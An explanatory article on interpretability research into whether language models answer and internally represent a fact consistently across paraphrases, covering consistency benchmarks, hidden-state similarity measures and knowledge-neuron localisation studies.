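# Do language models represent a fact the same way however it is worded?

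## What would it mean for a fact to be represented the same way under every wording?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. By training on large collections of text, it also learns many facts, which people can retrieve by asking a question or giving the start of a sentence. A fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). People can ask for the same fact in many ways, and a model that answers one wording correctly sometimes answers another incorrectly. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, want to know what happens inside the model in such cases, and in particular whether the same parts carry the fact each time.

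Suppose a model receives these four prompts:

- The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of
- The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of
- In which city is the Eiffel Tower?
- Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower?

The model answers "Lyon" to the last prompt and "Paris" to the rest. The prompts are paraphrases, or different wordings that ask for the same fact. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) scores cases like this by comparing the answers two at a time. Behavioural consistency is the share of pairs of paraphrases to which the model gives the same answer. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs for n wordings, so four wordings make six. The three pairs of "Paris" answers agree and the three pairs that include "Lyon" disagree, so consistency is 3/6, or 0.5. Accuracy on the same prompts is 0.75. A model that answered "Lyon" every time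 would score 1 for consistency and 0 for accuracy.

### How a model gets from a question to an answer

Most current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), which a stack of layers revises step by step. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

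Every layer has attention heads and an MLP block. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, which is how the end of a prompt comes to carry anything about the Eiffel Tower. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms every token's hidden state separately. In its standard form it takes a hidden state h and computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights, the numbers that training has set, and σ is a simple function such as one that turns negative values into zero. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe a rough division of labour: attention heads move and combine information across tokens, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts. Both add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. After the last layer the model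 scores every token in its vocabulary against the final hidden state, and those scores determine the next token.

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", the hidden states at "Tower" are therefore identical at every layer, because the text up to that point is identical. In "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?", the word "city" comes before "Tower" and can affect the hidden states there. So if two paraphrases share hidden states at the subject, the reason may only be word order.

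A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's hidden states. The logit lens needs no training. It converts an intermediate hidden state into word scores, which show which answer ranks highest at that layer. Either method can show that information is present. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers use activation patching, which copies a hidden state or a component's output from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues use one prompt about the Eiffel Tower that yields "Paris" and one about the Colosseum that yields "Rome". They then rerun the Colosseum prompt with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. In their example, the state at "Tower" in layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third under the logit lens, and patching it in changes the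 answer from "Rome" to "Paris". In that setting, this one state carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. Researchers can do the same with paraphrases by copying a state from a wording that yields "Paris" into the run that yields "Lyon".

### Four things that could stay the same

Paraphrase invariance means that a named quantity stays the same across paraphrases of one fact. The quantity must be named because there are at least four candidates. The most obvious is the model's answer, which behavioural consistency measures. The second is the hidden state at a given token and layer. The third is the set of attention heads and MLP blocks that causally produce the answer. The fourth is the stored weights. These do not change between prompts, so invariance here has to mean, more narrowly, that every wording draws on the same stored record of the fact and that a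 change to that record would change the answer under all of them.

None of these guarantees the others. A model can reach the same answer in different ways. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, consider the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have stored the author's birthplace, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. To study such shortcuts, they invented people with a name generator, so that the training data could not contain facts about them, and kept only the answers that appeared among a model's top three for at least five paraphrases. They collected more than 8,000 of these cases for each of three models (GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2). Models can evidently give consistent answers about people who do not exist, which is less surprising given that every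 paraphrase contains the same name.

The internal workings differed too. Exact recall depended on MLP blocks in the middle layers, whereas name-based shortcuts and guesses depended on late MLP blocks at the last token. A steady, correct answer is therefore not enough to tell whether a model used recall, a shortcut or a guess. Saynova and colleagues judged that GPT-2 XL likely relied on shortcuts for 510 of the 1,209 facts it completed correctly in a widely used test set. These results don't show that a model switches methods when someone rephrases a question, because the study compared different facts, not different wordings of one fact.

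Similar hidden states can also yield different answers. The model chooses its next word using the last token's final hidden state, h, and a vector for each candidate word, such as w_Paris and w_Lyon. If no other word is in contention, the model favours "Paris" whenever (w_Paris − w_Lyon) · h is positive, so only the component of h along w_Paris − w_Lyon affects the choice. In an artificial example, h has two numbers, the second of which is the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon". One wording gives (100, 1) and another gives (100, −1). The answers differ, although the cosine similarity of the two states is 0.9998, where 1 means that vectors point the same way. A third wording gives (−100, 1), which points in almost the opposite direction to (100, 1) but still yields "Paris". Both situations can arise in real hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions. In all but one of their models, Elazar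 and colleagues found almost no correlation between how hidden states clustered and how consistent the answers were.

Components are not a reliable guide either. Attention heads and MLP blocks all add to the same hidden state, so different sets of them can produce the same sum. Barez and colleagues warn that transformers can process the same information redundantly in many places, depending on the input, and that even a component with a large influence on the answer may account for little of how the model produces it. They also report that the components behind an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same. That finding concerns one model at different stages of training, so it is only an analogy for one model under different wordings. A single attention head might also take part in two runs but contribute different things, for example by copying from "Tower" in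 one prompt and from "city" in the other.

All of the model's weights are in place when it answers "Lyon", so their presence does not guarantee that it will retrieve the fact. Finding the components that matter during a run also does not settle which weights to change. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, looks for these components by damaging the subject's input and finding which restored states bring the answer back. Saynova and colleagues note that the parts it picks out may not be the best ones to alter for changing the fact. They add that causal tracing could still be right about where the fact is, because locating a fact and editing it may be different questions.

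### Which rewordings keep the fact

Invariance is desirable only across changes that keep the meaning of the question the same, so the definition of a paraphrase matters. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), a study of truthfulness in language models, gives a workable rule that paraphrased questions have the same truth conditions and introduce no new sub-questions. The table applies this rule to increasingly severe changes to "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of".

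| Change | Example | Same fact asked for? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The Eiffel Tower is situated in the city of | Yes |
| Syntax | The city where the Eiffel Tower is located is | Yes |
| Statement to question | In which city is the Eiffel Tower located? | Yes |
| Added instruction | Answer in one word: in which city is the Eiffel Tower located? | Yes, but the prompt now also sets a format |
| Translation | Dans quelle ville se trouve la tour Eiffel ? | Yes, in another language |
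| Reversed question | Which famous tower is located in Paris? | No, it supplies the object and asks for the subject |

An instruction about format adds no information about the Eiffel Tower, but other additions to a prompt can hint at the answer. Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Paraphrases*, separated changes of syntax from added information by generating about 34 million prompts from a common template. On their main collection of facts, BERT, an early model that fills in a blank in a sentence, was right 27.9% of the time with plain sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___". Adding a clause that described the missing object ("which is a country") raised this to 36.5%. When the same kind of hint was a noun phrase beside the blank, accuracy was 26.3%, slightly lower than with no hint. The researchers chose whichever hint worked best for each prompt, which inflates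 both figures with hints. Even so, the gap between them shows why changing syntax and information together makes it impossible to tell which one changed the answer.

The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished the reference of an expression, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can understand both without knowing this. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, draw on this idea to treat both paraphrases and translations as different presentations of one meaning. There is good reason to separate the two when studying a model's internals, because a paraphrase usually preserves the subject's name token for token, while a translation may replace every token in the prompt. Typos differ from both, since they change the spelling but not the choice of words.

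A question and its reverse involve the same subject, relation and object, but they have different answers, and the reversed question often has several. For example, reversing "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" gives "Which tower is in Paris?", which has many correct answers. Elazar and colleagues left reversed questions out of their consistency test for this reason.

Negating a sentence changes its meaning, so the result is not a paraphrase. "The Eiffel Tower is not located in the city of" differs from the original prompt by one word, but "Paris" is now the one city that makes it false. Elazar and colleagues use the prompts "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" to argue that a consistent model should complete the two differently, and they cite earlier studies in which models tended to produce both a fact and its negation. A model that ignored the word "not" would give the same answer to both Eiffel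 Tower prompts, and one of those answers would be wrong.

### ParaRel and what came after it

Early tests of factual knowledge in language models often used one sentence pattern per relation, so they could not show whether the answer depended on the pattern. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues released ParaRel, a collection of 328 paraphrases for 38 relations, with between 2 and 20 patterns per relation. They started with the single patterns from an existing test and added the correct paraphrases from an automatically built collection. They then extracted more patterns from Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a known fact, and annotators wrote others. Two more experts reviewed all the patterns and discarded those they could not agree on. When graduate students checked a sample, their judgements matched the intended labels for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3%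 of the control pairs.

The test inserts a subject into every pattern of a relation, such as "Seinfeld premiered on ___" and "Seinfeld originally aired on ___", and checks whether the model fills the blank with the same object. The score is the pairwise one from the Eiffel Tower example, averaged over relations. The test covers only the 31 relations in which each subject has a single object, because a model can name Albania in one pattern and Bulgaria in another as a neighbour of Greece without contradiction. The model's answers are restricted to a list of plausible objects for each relation, which makes agreement easier.

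Even with this help, the models of the time did poorly. The best of them, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both patterns in 61.1% of pairs. It was right on 48.1% of facts with the original patterns but on only 29.5% under every pattern. Its consistency ranged from 92% for capitals to 44% for ownership, and was 67.5% even when two patterns differed only in syntax. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam but completed "is native to" with Madagascar. Its answers could also be consistent but wrong, as when it attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under three different patterns.

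These scores come from small models that fill in blanks, so they are weak evidence about current systems. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 later models with free-form answers. They filtered their paraphrases for equivalence and had people check about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the dataset. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time with the original wordings and 37.4% on average across paraphrases. These averages were close because gains on some questions offset losses on others. For about 30% of the questions, GPT-4.1's answers to different wordings received conflicting labels (correct, incorrect or not attempted). Random sampling cannot explain these conflicts, because the models ran with deterministic decoding.

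The 30% is not directly comparable with BERT's 61.1%, because Faghih and colleagues counted a question as conflicting if any of its wordings disagreed and treated two different wrong answers as agreement. Under their method, the Eiffel Tower example would count as a full conflict.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the worst case. They trained a small model to write paraphrases that would cause wrong answers but that another model would judge equivalent to the original question. GPT-5 was the most robust of the eight models they tested. Among questions it had originally answered correctly, a single paraphrase caused an error in 4.5% to 9.9% of cases, depending on the question set and the size of the paraphrasing model. With five attempts, at least one caused an error in 12% to 26% of cases, compared with 71% to 87% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Ordinary users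 would encounter these errors less often because they do not search for damaging wordings, and some of the failures may come from paraphrases that the judging model wrongly accepted as equivalent.

### Two hypotheses about unstable answers

According to the shared-representation hypothesis, a model stores a fact once, in a form that does not depend on wording, but fails to output it under some wordings. When the model answers "Lyon", its link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris would still be intact, and the error would arise somewhere between that link and the output.

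Faghih and colleagues favour this reading. Models in their tests often answered a question correctly under at least one paraphrase after failing on the original, and they conclude that the knowledge is present but retrieved inconsistently (in the terms common in this literature, encoded but not reliably recalled). When models wrote their own paraphrases before answering, the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models. These results are easy to overinterpret, however. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% correct to 12.3%, but its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so much of the change came from attempting more answers. A model that is guessing also has more chances to be right when it is given several wordings.

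Under the wording-bound hypothesis, a model has no single record of a fact. During training it processes "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower" as different strings of tokens, and it may learn something separate from each. It could learn one strongly and the other weakly or not at all. If its answers agreed across the two wordings, that would mean only that training had covered both.

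Ohmer and colleagues argue that a model that learns each form separately can still look consistent when it is right, because the right answer is the same in every form, but its mistakes have no such reason to match. They found that GPT-3.5 was generally more consistent on tasks where it was more accurate, and inferred that at least part of its consistency did not come from an understanding independent of form. Similarly, in ParaRel, BERT-large had a consistency of 65.2% on facts that at least one wording retrieved, and 48.1% on the rest. These results are also compatible with the shared-representation hypothesis, because a model might store a fact more strongly when the training text repeats it often, allowing more wordings to retrieve it.

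Falls in accuracy are similarly ambiguous. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two models with about 7 billion parameters scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on science questions when they were reworded. If the original questions were in the training data, the models might have memorised their exact wording, which would be the plainest form of wording-bound storage. But Navarro Carranza did not check the training data for the questions, and some of the paraphrases differed in meaning from the originals.

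Answers alone are unlikely to show which hypothesis is right, because each can explain both agreement and disagreement. The hypotheses are easier to tell apart by what they predict inside the model. If the representation is shared, hidden states should carry "Paris" at some point even in the run that ends in "Lyon", and a probe that works on one wording should work on others. An edit, which is a targeted change to the weights intended to replace one fact with another, should also hold under every paraphrase. If the representations are tied to particular wordings, different wordings should depend on different components or weights, and an edit could change the answer for one phrasing but not for another.

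The truth could also lie between the two hypotheses. A model might use one record of a fact for most statements and a weaker one for questions, or it might store each famous fact in a single record and each obscure one as scattered traces. Some answers fit neither hypothesis. A model that answers "Sweden" because a person's name sounds Swedish may not have stored any fact about that person.

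## Do reworded sentences produce similar hidden states?

If a model stores a fact once, prompts that ask for it in different words should produce similar hidden states at some point before the model answers. Researchers disagree about how similar these states are. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measure similarity and which tokens and layers they examine.

### How researchers measure similarity

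The most common measure is cosine similarity. For two hidden states a and b it equals a·b / (|a||b|), which ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. States that are almost parallel can still yield different answers, and a paraphrase can even score lower than a prompt about another fact. Suppose that hidden states have only three numbers and that the last token of three prompts has these states:

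| Prompt | Common to all prompts | Wording | Lead of "Paris" over "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower? | 20 | −3 | 1 |
| The Colosseum is located in the city of | 20 | 3 | −1 |

The first prompt has a cosine similarity of 392/410, or 0.956, with its paraphrase and 408/410, or 0.995, with the Colosseum prompt. Both values are close to 1, and the Colosseum prompt has the higher one even though its answer is different. The large number that all the prompts share inflates both values. Without it, the similarities are −0.8 with the paraphrase and 0.8 with the Colosseum prompt.

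Another approach is to find each state's nearest neighbours. Adding the same vector to every state does not change the distances between them, so the 20 they all share has no effect here. But the first prompt is 6 units from its paraphrase and only 2 from the Colosseum prompt, so its nearest neighbour is still not its paraphrase.

A third approach compares states only within a subspace, a chosen set of directions. In the last column alone, the paraphrases are identical and the Colosseum prompt differs from them. But in a real model, researchers must find the relevant directions from data, and the result depends on the method they use.

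The choice of token matters because the model uses the last token's state to predict the next word. If one prompt about the Eiffel Tower ends in "of", the next word may be a city name, while a prompt that ends in a question mark could lead to an answer that begins with "The". Their last states may differ for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore average the states of several tokens, which discards most information about word order, or join them into one long vector, which keeps it.

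Layers differ because early states mostly reflect the words of the input, while the final ones are close to producing the output. *TokDrift* (2025) compared hidden states for computer code before and after changes that did not affect what the code does. Their cosine similarity was mostly high in the middle layers and dropped at the last one, although a few spacing changes kept it low even in the middle. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related trend when comparing states between models rather than within one. Scrambled sentences aligned nearly as well as intact ones at the first layer but less well in deeper layers, while paraphrases moved closer to intact sentences.

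### Early evidence of grouping by sentence pattern

In their 2021 ParaRel study, Elazar and colleagues examined hidden states as well as answers. They took the last-layer state at the blank in prompts such as "The capital of Wales is ___" and "Wales's capital, ___". In a two-dimensional plot of BERT-large's states for capitals, most groups matched a sentence pattern, and only a few matched a country. If the states mainly reflected the fact, prompts about Wales would group together whatever their wording.

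To check this numerically, they ran a clustering algorithm on each relation twice, once with as many clusters as there were patterns and once with as many as there were subjects. They scored the clusters by V-measure, which is highest when each cluster contains only one label and each label falls in only one cluster. The clusters matched the patterns better than the subjects, and using objects instead of subjects gave similar results.

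BERT-large answered questions about capitals very consistently, even though its hidden states grouped by wording. Elazar and colleagues concluded that only part of the hidden state explains the answer. They suggested one possible reason, which is that distances between states largely reflect features of the sentence that do not affect the answer. The wording column in the three-number example affects distances in the same way. Their analysis covered only the last layer of small models that fill in blanks, so states could still have grouped by fact in earlier layers.

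### Similar meanings in the central layers

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, examined every layer of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and repeated the main tests on Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. They took about 2,000 English sentences, asked ChatGPT to paraphrase each one with different syntax, and discarded pairs with too many words in common. One pair was "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". Each sentence also had translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars".

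Their similarity score compares the arrangement of the original sentences with the arrangement of the paraphrases. For each original, they find its nearest neighbour among the other originals. They then take the paraphrases of those two sentences and rank how close the second is to the first among all paraphrases. They do the same in the opposite direction. If the average rank is R both ways and there are N sentences, the score is

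1 − 2R/N

With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 1 gives a score of 0.999, an average rank of 100 gives 0.9, and random ranks, which average about 1,000, give 0. A high score therefore means that the two sets have a similar overall layout, but the sentence closest to a given sentence may not be its own paraphrase.

In DeepSeek-V3, paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their score didn't clearly fall until the last layer. Translations followed a similar pattern but scored slightly higher, while randomly paired sentences scored about 0 throughout. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) likewise found that translated pairs had more similar states than unrelated pairs, most clearly in the middle layers. Syntax twins, by contrast, scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the states of the last tokens into one vector. The pattern for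 paraphrases was less regular in Gemma3-12b, where similarity peaked much earlier and then fell to its lowest point.

Acevedo and colleagues then tried to remove the meaning. They averaged the states of a sentence's six translations to get a vector T, which should retain what the translations share and blur what is particular to each language. From the English sentence's state X they subtracted the component along T:

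X − (X·T / |T|²) T

Removing this vector from both sentences in each pair made paraphrases much less similar, mainly in the middle layers. Removing an unrelated sentence's vector had a smaller effect. The researchers built syntax vectors in the same way, by averaging the hidden states of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech.

They also used a stricter test, measuring how often a sentence's own paraphrase is among the three with the highest cosine similarity to it. This would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. The table gives the result at each model's best layer.

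| Removed from the sentence | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 91% | 55% |
| Its meaning vector | 66% | 66% | 42% |
| Another sentence's meaning vector | 83% | 88% | 53% |
| Its syntax vector | 90% | 92% | 64% |

A single averaged direction thus carries much, but not all, of what makes a sentence recognisable under another wording. Two thirds of the paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3 could still be found without it. The last row also shows that the result depends on the measure, since removing syntax made paraphrases easier to find by cosine similarity but lowered their similarity on the neighbour-based score.

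The study is good evidence that the central layers represent a sentence's general meaning similarly when it is reworded. It is less relevant to stored facts. The sentences were statements of at most ten words, and the researchers had asked for sentence templates without proper nouns, so the study hardly tested facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower. The researchers also did not alter any hidden states to see how the model's output would change.

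### Directions that change with the meaning

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, come closer to testing factual recall because many of their sentences are questions. They propose that, around any given sentence, rewording mostly moves the hidden state along "nuisance" directions, while a change of meaning moves it along others, which they call "invariant" because paraphrasing hardly affects them.

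They built 1,400 groups of 41 sentences (57,400 in all) to find these directions. One group starts from "What is the official language of France?" and includes 20 paraphrases, such as "Which language holds official status in France?". Another ten sentences change a detail, as in "What is the national currency of France?", and ten change the topic, as in "What is the longest river in South America?".

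For every variant they subtract the original question's last-token state from the variant's. They collect the differences for paraphrases in one matrix, S_same, and the differences for changed meanings in another, S_changed, so that vᵀSv gives the average squared movement along a direction v. They then look for the directions with the highest ratio

λ(v) = vᵀS_changed v / vᵀS_same v

If changes of meaning produce an average squared movement of 9 along some direction and paraphrases produce 1, then λ is 9. Finding the directions is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Adding a small constant to S_same keeps the ratio finite along directions in which no paraphrase moved the hidden state. Half of each group is used to find the directions and the other half to test them.

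In the researchers' plotted example, from a Llama model, the highest ratios generally rose with depth, and the separation was strongest in the middle-to-late layers. They also measured how much of the difference between two groups' average states lay outside the invariant directions. Across nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, this share was about 0.01 to 0.02 in the groups they report. In a layer-by-layer comparison, the share was mostly between 0.3 and 0.7 for standard principal component analysis, which picks directions by overall variance. However, comparing groups is a fairly easy test, because distinguishing questions about France from questions about cats is much easier than distinguishing France's language from its currency.

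Their intervention is more informative. They replaced the invariant part of one question's hidden state with the invariant part of another's, left the rest unchanged and let the model continue. They then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 if they stay the same.

| Source of the replacement | Invariant part replaced | Nuisance part replaced |
|---|---|---|
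| Paraphrase | 0.03–0.05 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Changed meaning, same group | 0.34–0.43 | 0.11–0.14 |

When the invariant part came from a different group, the divergence was about 0.98. The invariant directions therefore affect the output, and much more so when the meaning changes. But in the first row, swapping in a paraphrase's nuisance part changed the output about three times as much as swapping in its invariant part. So the nuisance part, which varies with wording and which the method treats as unimportant to meaning, still influences the next token.

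Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the nuisance part probably retains some meaning. They also find a new set of directions for every group, so their results do not show that a model has one general subspace for meaning. Each set is based on only ten changed sentences, so at most ten directions can have a ratio above zero, although the analysis usually keeps 32. The study reports shifts in probabilities, but not how often a replacement changed the model's answer from "French" to "euro".

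### Sentences with nearly the same words

Two paraphrases about the Eiffel Tower may have similar states only because both mention the Eiffel Tower. A fair test needs a third sentence with nearly the same words and a different fact. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" should be closer to "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower" than to "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". This is a demanding standard, particularly for averages over tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, the Paris and Rome sentences have identical states at every token before the city, so most of what goes into the two averages is the same. (Whether the states separate true statements from false ones is another matter, which calls for a trained probe.)

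Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on prompts that leave the answer out. One of their triplets is:

- Original: Justin Fleming was originally from
- Paraphrase: Justin Fleming was native to
- Distractor: Andrew Durante is originally from

A layer passes if its hidden states for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the hidden state for the distractor. The study ran 125,000 of these comparisons on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, using facts from CounterFact, a dataset for testing model edits. It also tested two embedding models, which are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

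Shared words distorted similarity at every layer of the ordinary language models. With averaged token states, success typically dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. Last-token states did consistently worse on these prompts. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact but did poorly on image captions that differed only in an attribute or relation, such as "open pizza boxes" and "closed pizza boxes".

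The dip in the middle is compatible with Acevedo and colleagues' finding that similarity is highest there, because they did not add distractors with nearly the same words. In a central layer, paraphrases can be close together compared with 2,000 assorted sentences, while a near-copy with a different subject is even closer. The studies also used different models and different ways of combining tokens, so distractors may not fully explain the difference. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a similar result to Rizwan and colleagues for single words. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word form produced higher cosine similarity than a shared meaning.

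Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested models on pairs of sentences with almost the same vocabulary, only some of which are paraphrases. "Rome is south of Paris" and "Paris is south of Rome" would be a pair with different meanings. Deng matched the paraphrases and non-paraphrases so that word overlap could not be used to tell them apart. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the cosine similarity of separately processed sentences distinguished the two groups with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

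When the model read both sentences in one prompt, a linear probe on the last token identified paraphrases with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one lowered the probe to chance. The pattern also held for duplicate questions. In a version that paired every question once with a duplicate and once with a similarly worded non-duplicate, scores were 0.58 to 0.62 when the model read the questions separately and 0.80 to 0.83 when it read them together.

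Deng concludes that models compute sameness of meaning when they process both sentences together and do not store it in the vector for either one. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on what counts as storing. A small network that Deng trained on 49,000 pairs, with access to all the token states of the separately processed sentences, scored 0.68 to 0.87. Those states therefore contained at least some of the information, in a form that cosine similarity and linear probes could not detect. The ability to compare sentences when they are processed together is also of little help in ordinary use, where a model receives one wording of a question and has no second one to compare it with.

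### Similar questions and missing answers

"The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" states the tower's location, so a model can represent that sentence and its paraphrase similarly just by processing the words, without having learned anything about the Eiffel Tower in training. The results of Acevedo and colleagues, and Deng's results on statements, concern this kind of similarity.

Prompts that leave the answer out are better evidence, but a layer could still pass the test without representing the fact. In the example from Rizwan and colleagues, the original and the paraphrase share the name Justin Fleming and the distractor does not. A layer could pass by representing only who the prompt is about and what it asks for, without representing where Fleming came from. To pass, it would also have to represent the two men differently even if they came from the same town. A layer could pass with an invented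 person too. "Mira Tolvanen was born in" and "The birthplace of Mira Tolvanen is" should have similar states in any model that processes English well, although there is no birthplace to recall.

Similar hidden states before the answer appears may therefore show only that the model has represented the same question twice. Doing so is probably necessary for reliable recall, but a model can represent a question correctly and still fail to answer it. Yu and colleagues caused errors with paraphrases that had passed a check for equivalent meaning, and the answers can still diverge in the later layers.

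Low similarity is also weak evidence that a model stores a fact separately for each wording. A model can use the same stored record for two prompts and still end in very different states because one prompt calls for "Paris" and the other for a full sentence. To connect similarity with recall, researchers would need to compare the states from wordings that elicit the correct fact with the states from wordings that don't, then swap parts of those states to see which differences change the answer.

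## Do the neurons and layers credited with a fact stay the same when the question is reworded?

Researchers can test this more directly than by comparing hidden states if they find the parts of the model that produce the answer under one wording and check whether the same parts produce it under another. They have mostly used two methods. One attributes the answer to individual units inside the MLP blocks, known as knowledge neurons, and the other, causal tracing, attributes it to particular tokens and layers. With both methods, the location often changes when the question is reworded, but it is hard to tell how much of that change comes from the model and how much from the method.

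### How researchers find knowledge neurons

An MLP block computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The inner part, σ(W₁h + b₁), is a list of thousands of numbers, and each position in the list is a neuron. The number at that position, called the neuron's activation, sets how strongly one column of W₂ contributes to the output. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed that a few of these neurons store each fact. This section describes their procedure as Niu, Liu and colleagues applied it in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024).

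It starts by scoring every neuron on a single prompt. If a neuron has the activation w in a normal run, its score is

w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P(v) is the probability of the correct answer when researchers set this neuron's activation to v, and P′ is the rate at which that probability changes. In effect, they turn the neuron up from 0 to its usual value and add up the changes in probability along the way. For one neuron varied on its own, the total is simply P(w) − P(0). If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.70, and would give it 0.30 with the neuron turned off, the neuron scores 0.40.

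Next, researchers keep the neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score. If the best neuron scores 0.40, the cutoff is 0.08. This list may include neurons that respond to the prompt's grammar or to a particular word in it, so researchers finally repeat the scoring on other wordings and keep only the neurons that appear on enough of the lists. Niu and colleagues start by requiring a neuron to appear on the lists for at least 70% of the prompts. They then raise or lower this requirement in steps of five percentage points until between two and five neurons remain.

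This last step makes the method a poor test of paraphrase invariance. The method discards neurons that too few wordings share and lowers the threshold if too few neurons remain, so finding four neurons that carry a fact under most of its wordings is weak evidence for a shared representation. When Niu and colleagues applied the method to ParaRel facts in Llama 2 7B, an average of less than one neuron met the 70% requirement in 12 of the 34 relations they list. For one relation, they had to lower the requirement to about 36% on average.

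They also compared the full patterns of scores, which avoids the cutoffs. They scale each prompt's pattern to length 1, put the n patterns side by side in a matrix and take its largest singular value, σ₁. Their similarity score is

(σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

This measure is 1 if all the patterns are parallel and 0 if they are all at right angles. With two prompts, it equals the absolute value of the cosine similarity between their patterns. In Llama 2 7B it ranged from 0.16 to 0.80 depending on the relation, so prompts drew on much the same neurons for some kinds of fact but not for others.

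Even a neuron that the search finds under every wording may not store a fact. Niu and colleagues ran the same search on grammar, and it found one neuron in BERT for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Turning it off also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. But turning off the neurons for singular and plural rarely changed which word the model preferred, lowering accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

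### Different neurons for different wordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, left out the sharing requirement and compared the separate lists. They tested GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 27,610 facts from ParaRel. They scored neurons with Dai and colleagues' method and two later variants to check that their results did not depend on the scoring method.

Chen and colleagues' overlap score has a strict and a relaxed version. Suppose three wordings of a fact yield the neuron lists {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {c, e, f}. Only one of the six different neurons, c, appears on all three lists, so the strict score is 1/6. The relaxed score counts every neuron that appears on more than one list, which adds b and gives 2/6. They used the relaxed version to reduce the influence of errors in the lists, and called a fact consistent if it scored above 0.1.

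| Model | Facts that all three methods call inconsistent | Average overlap, consistent facts | Average overlap, inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.21–0.25 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 0.20–0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.16–0.19 | 0.03 |

From these results and the experiments below, the paper concludes that for inconsistent facts, the neurons are tied to the wording of the question and not to the fact. To support dividing facts into consistent and inconsistent ones, it reports a statistical test showing that the two groups differ greatly in overlap. But the groups were formed by splitting the facts according to overlap, so their averages were bound to differ. The test therefore doesn't show that there are two kinds of fact, any more than a height difference between people above and below 170 cm shows that there are two kinds of people.

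The neurons credited with consistent facts do not overlap much across wordings either. With Dai and colleagues' method, the average overlap in Llama 3 8B was 0.16, so about five out of six neurons credited with such a fact appeared under only one wording. Either hardly any fact has a stable set of neurons or the lists of credited neurons contain a lot of noise.

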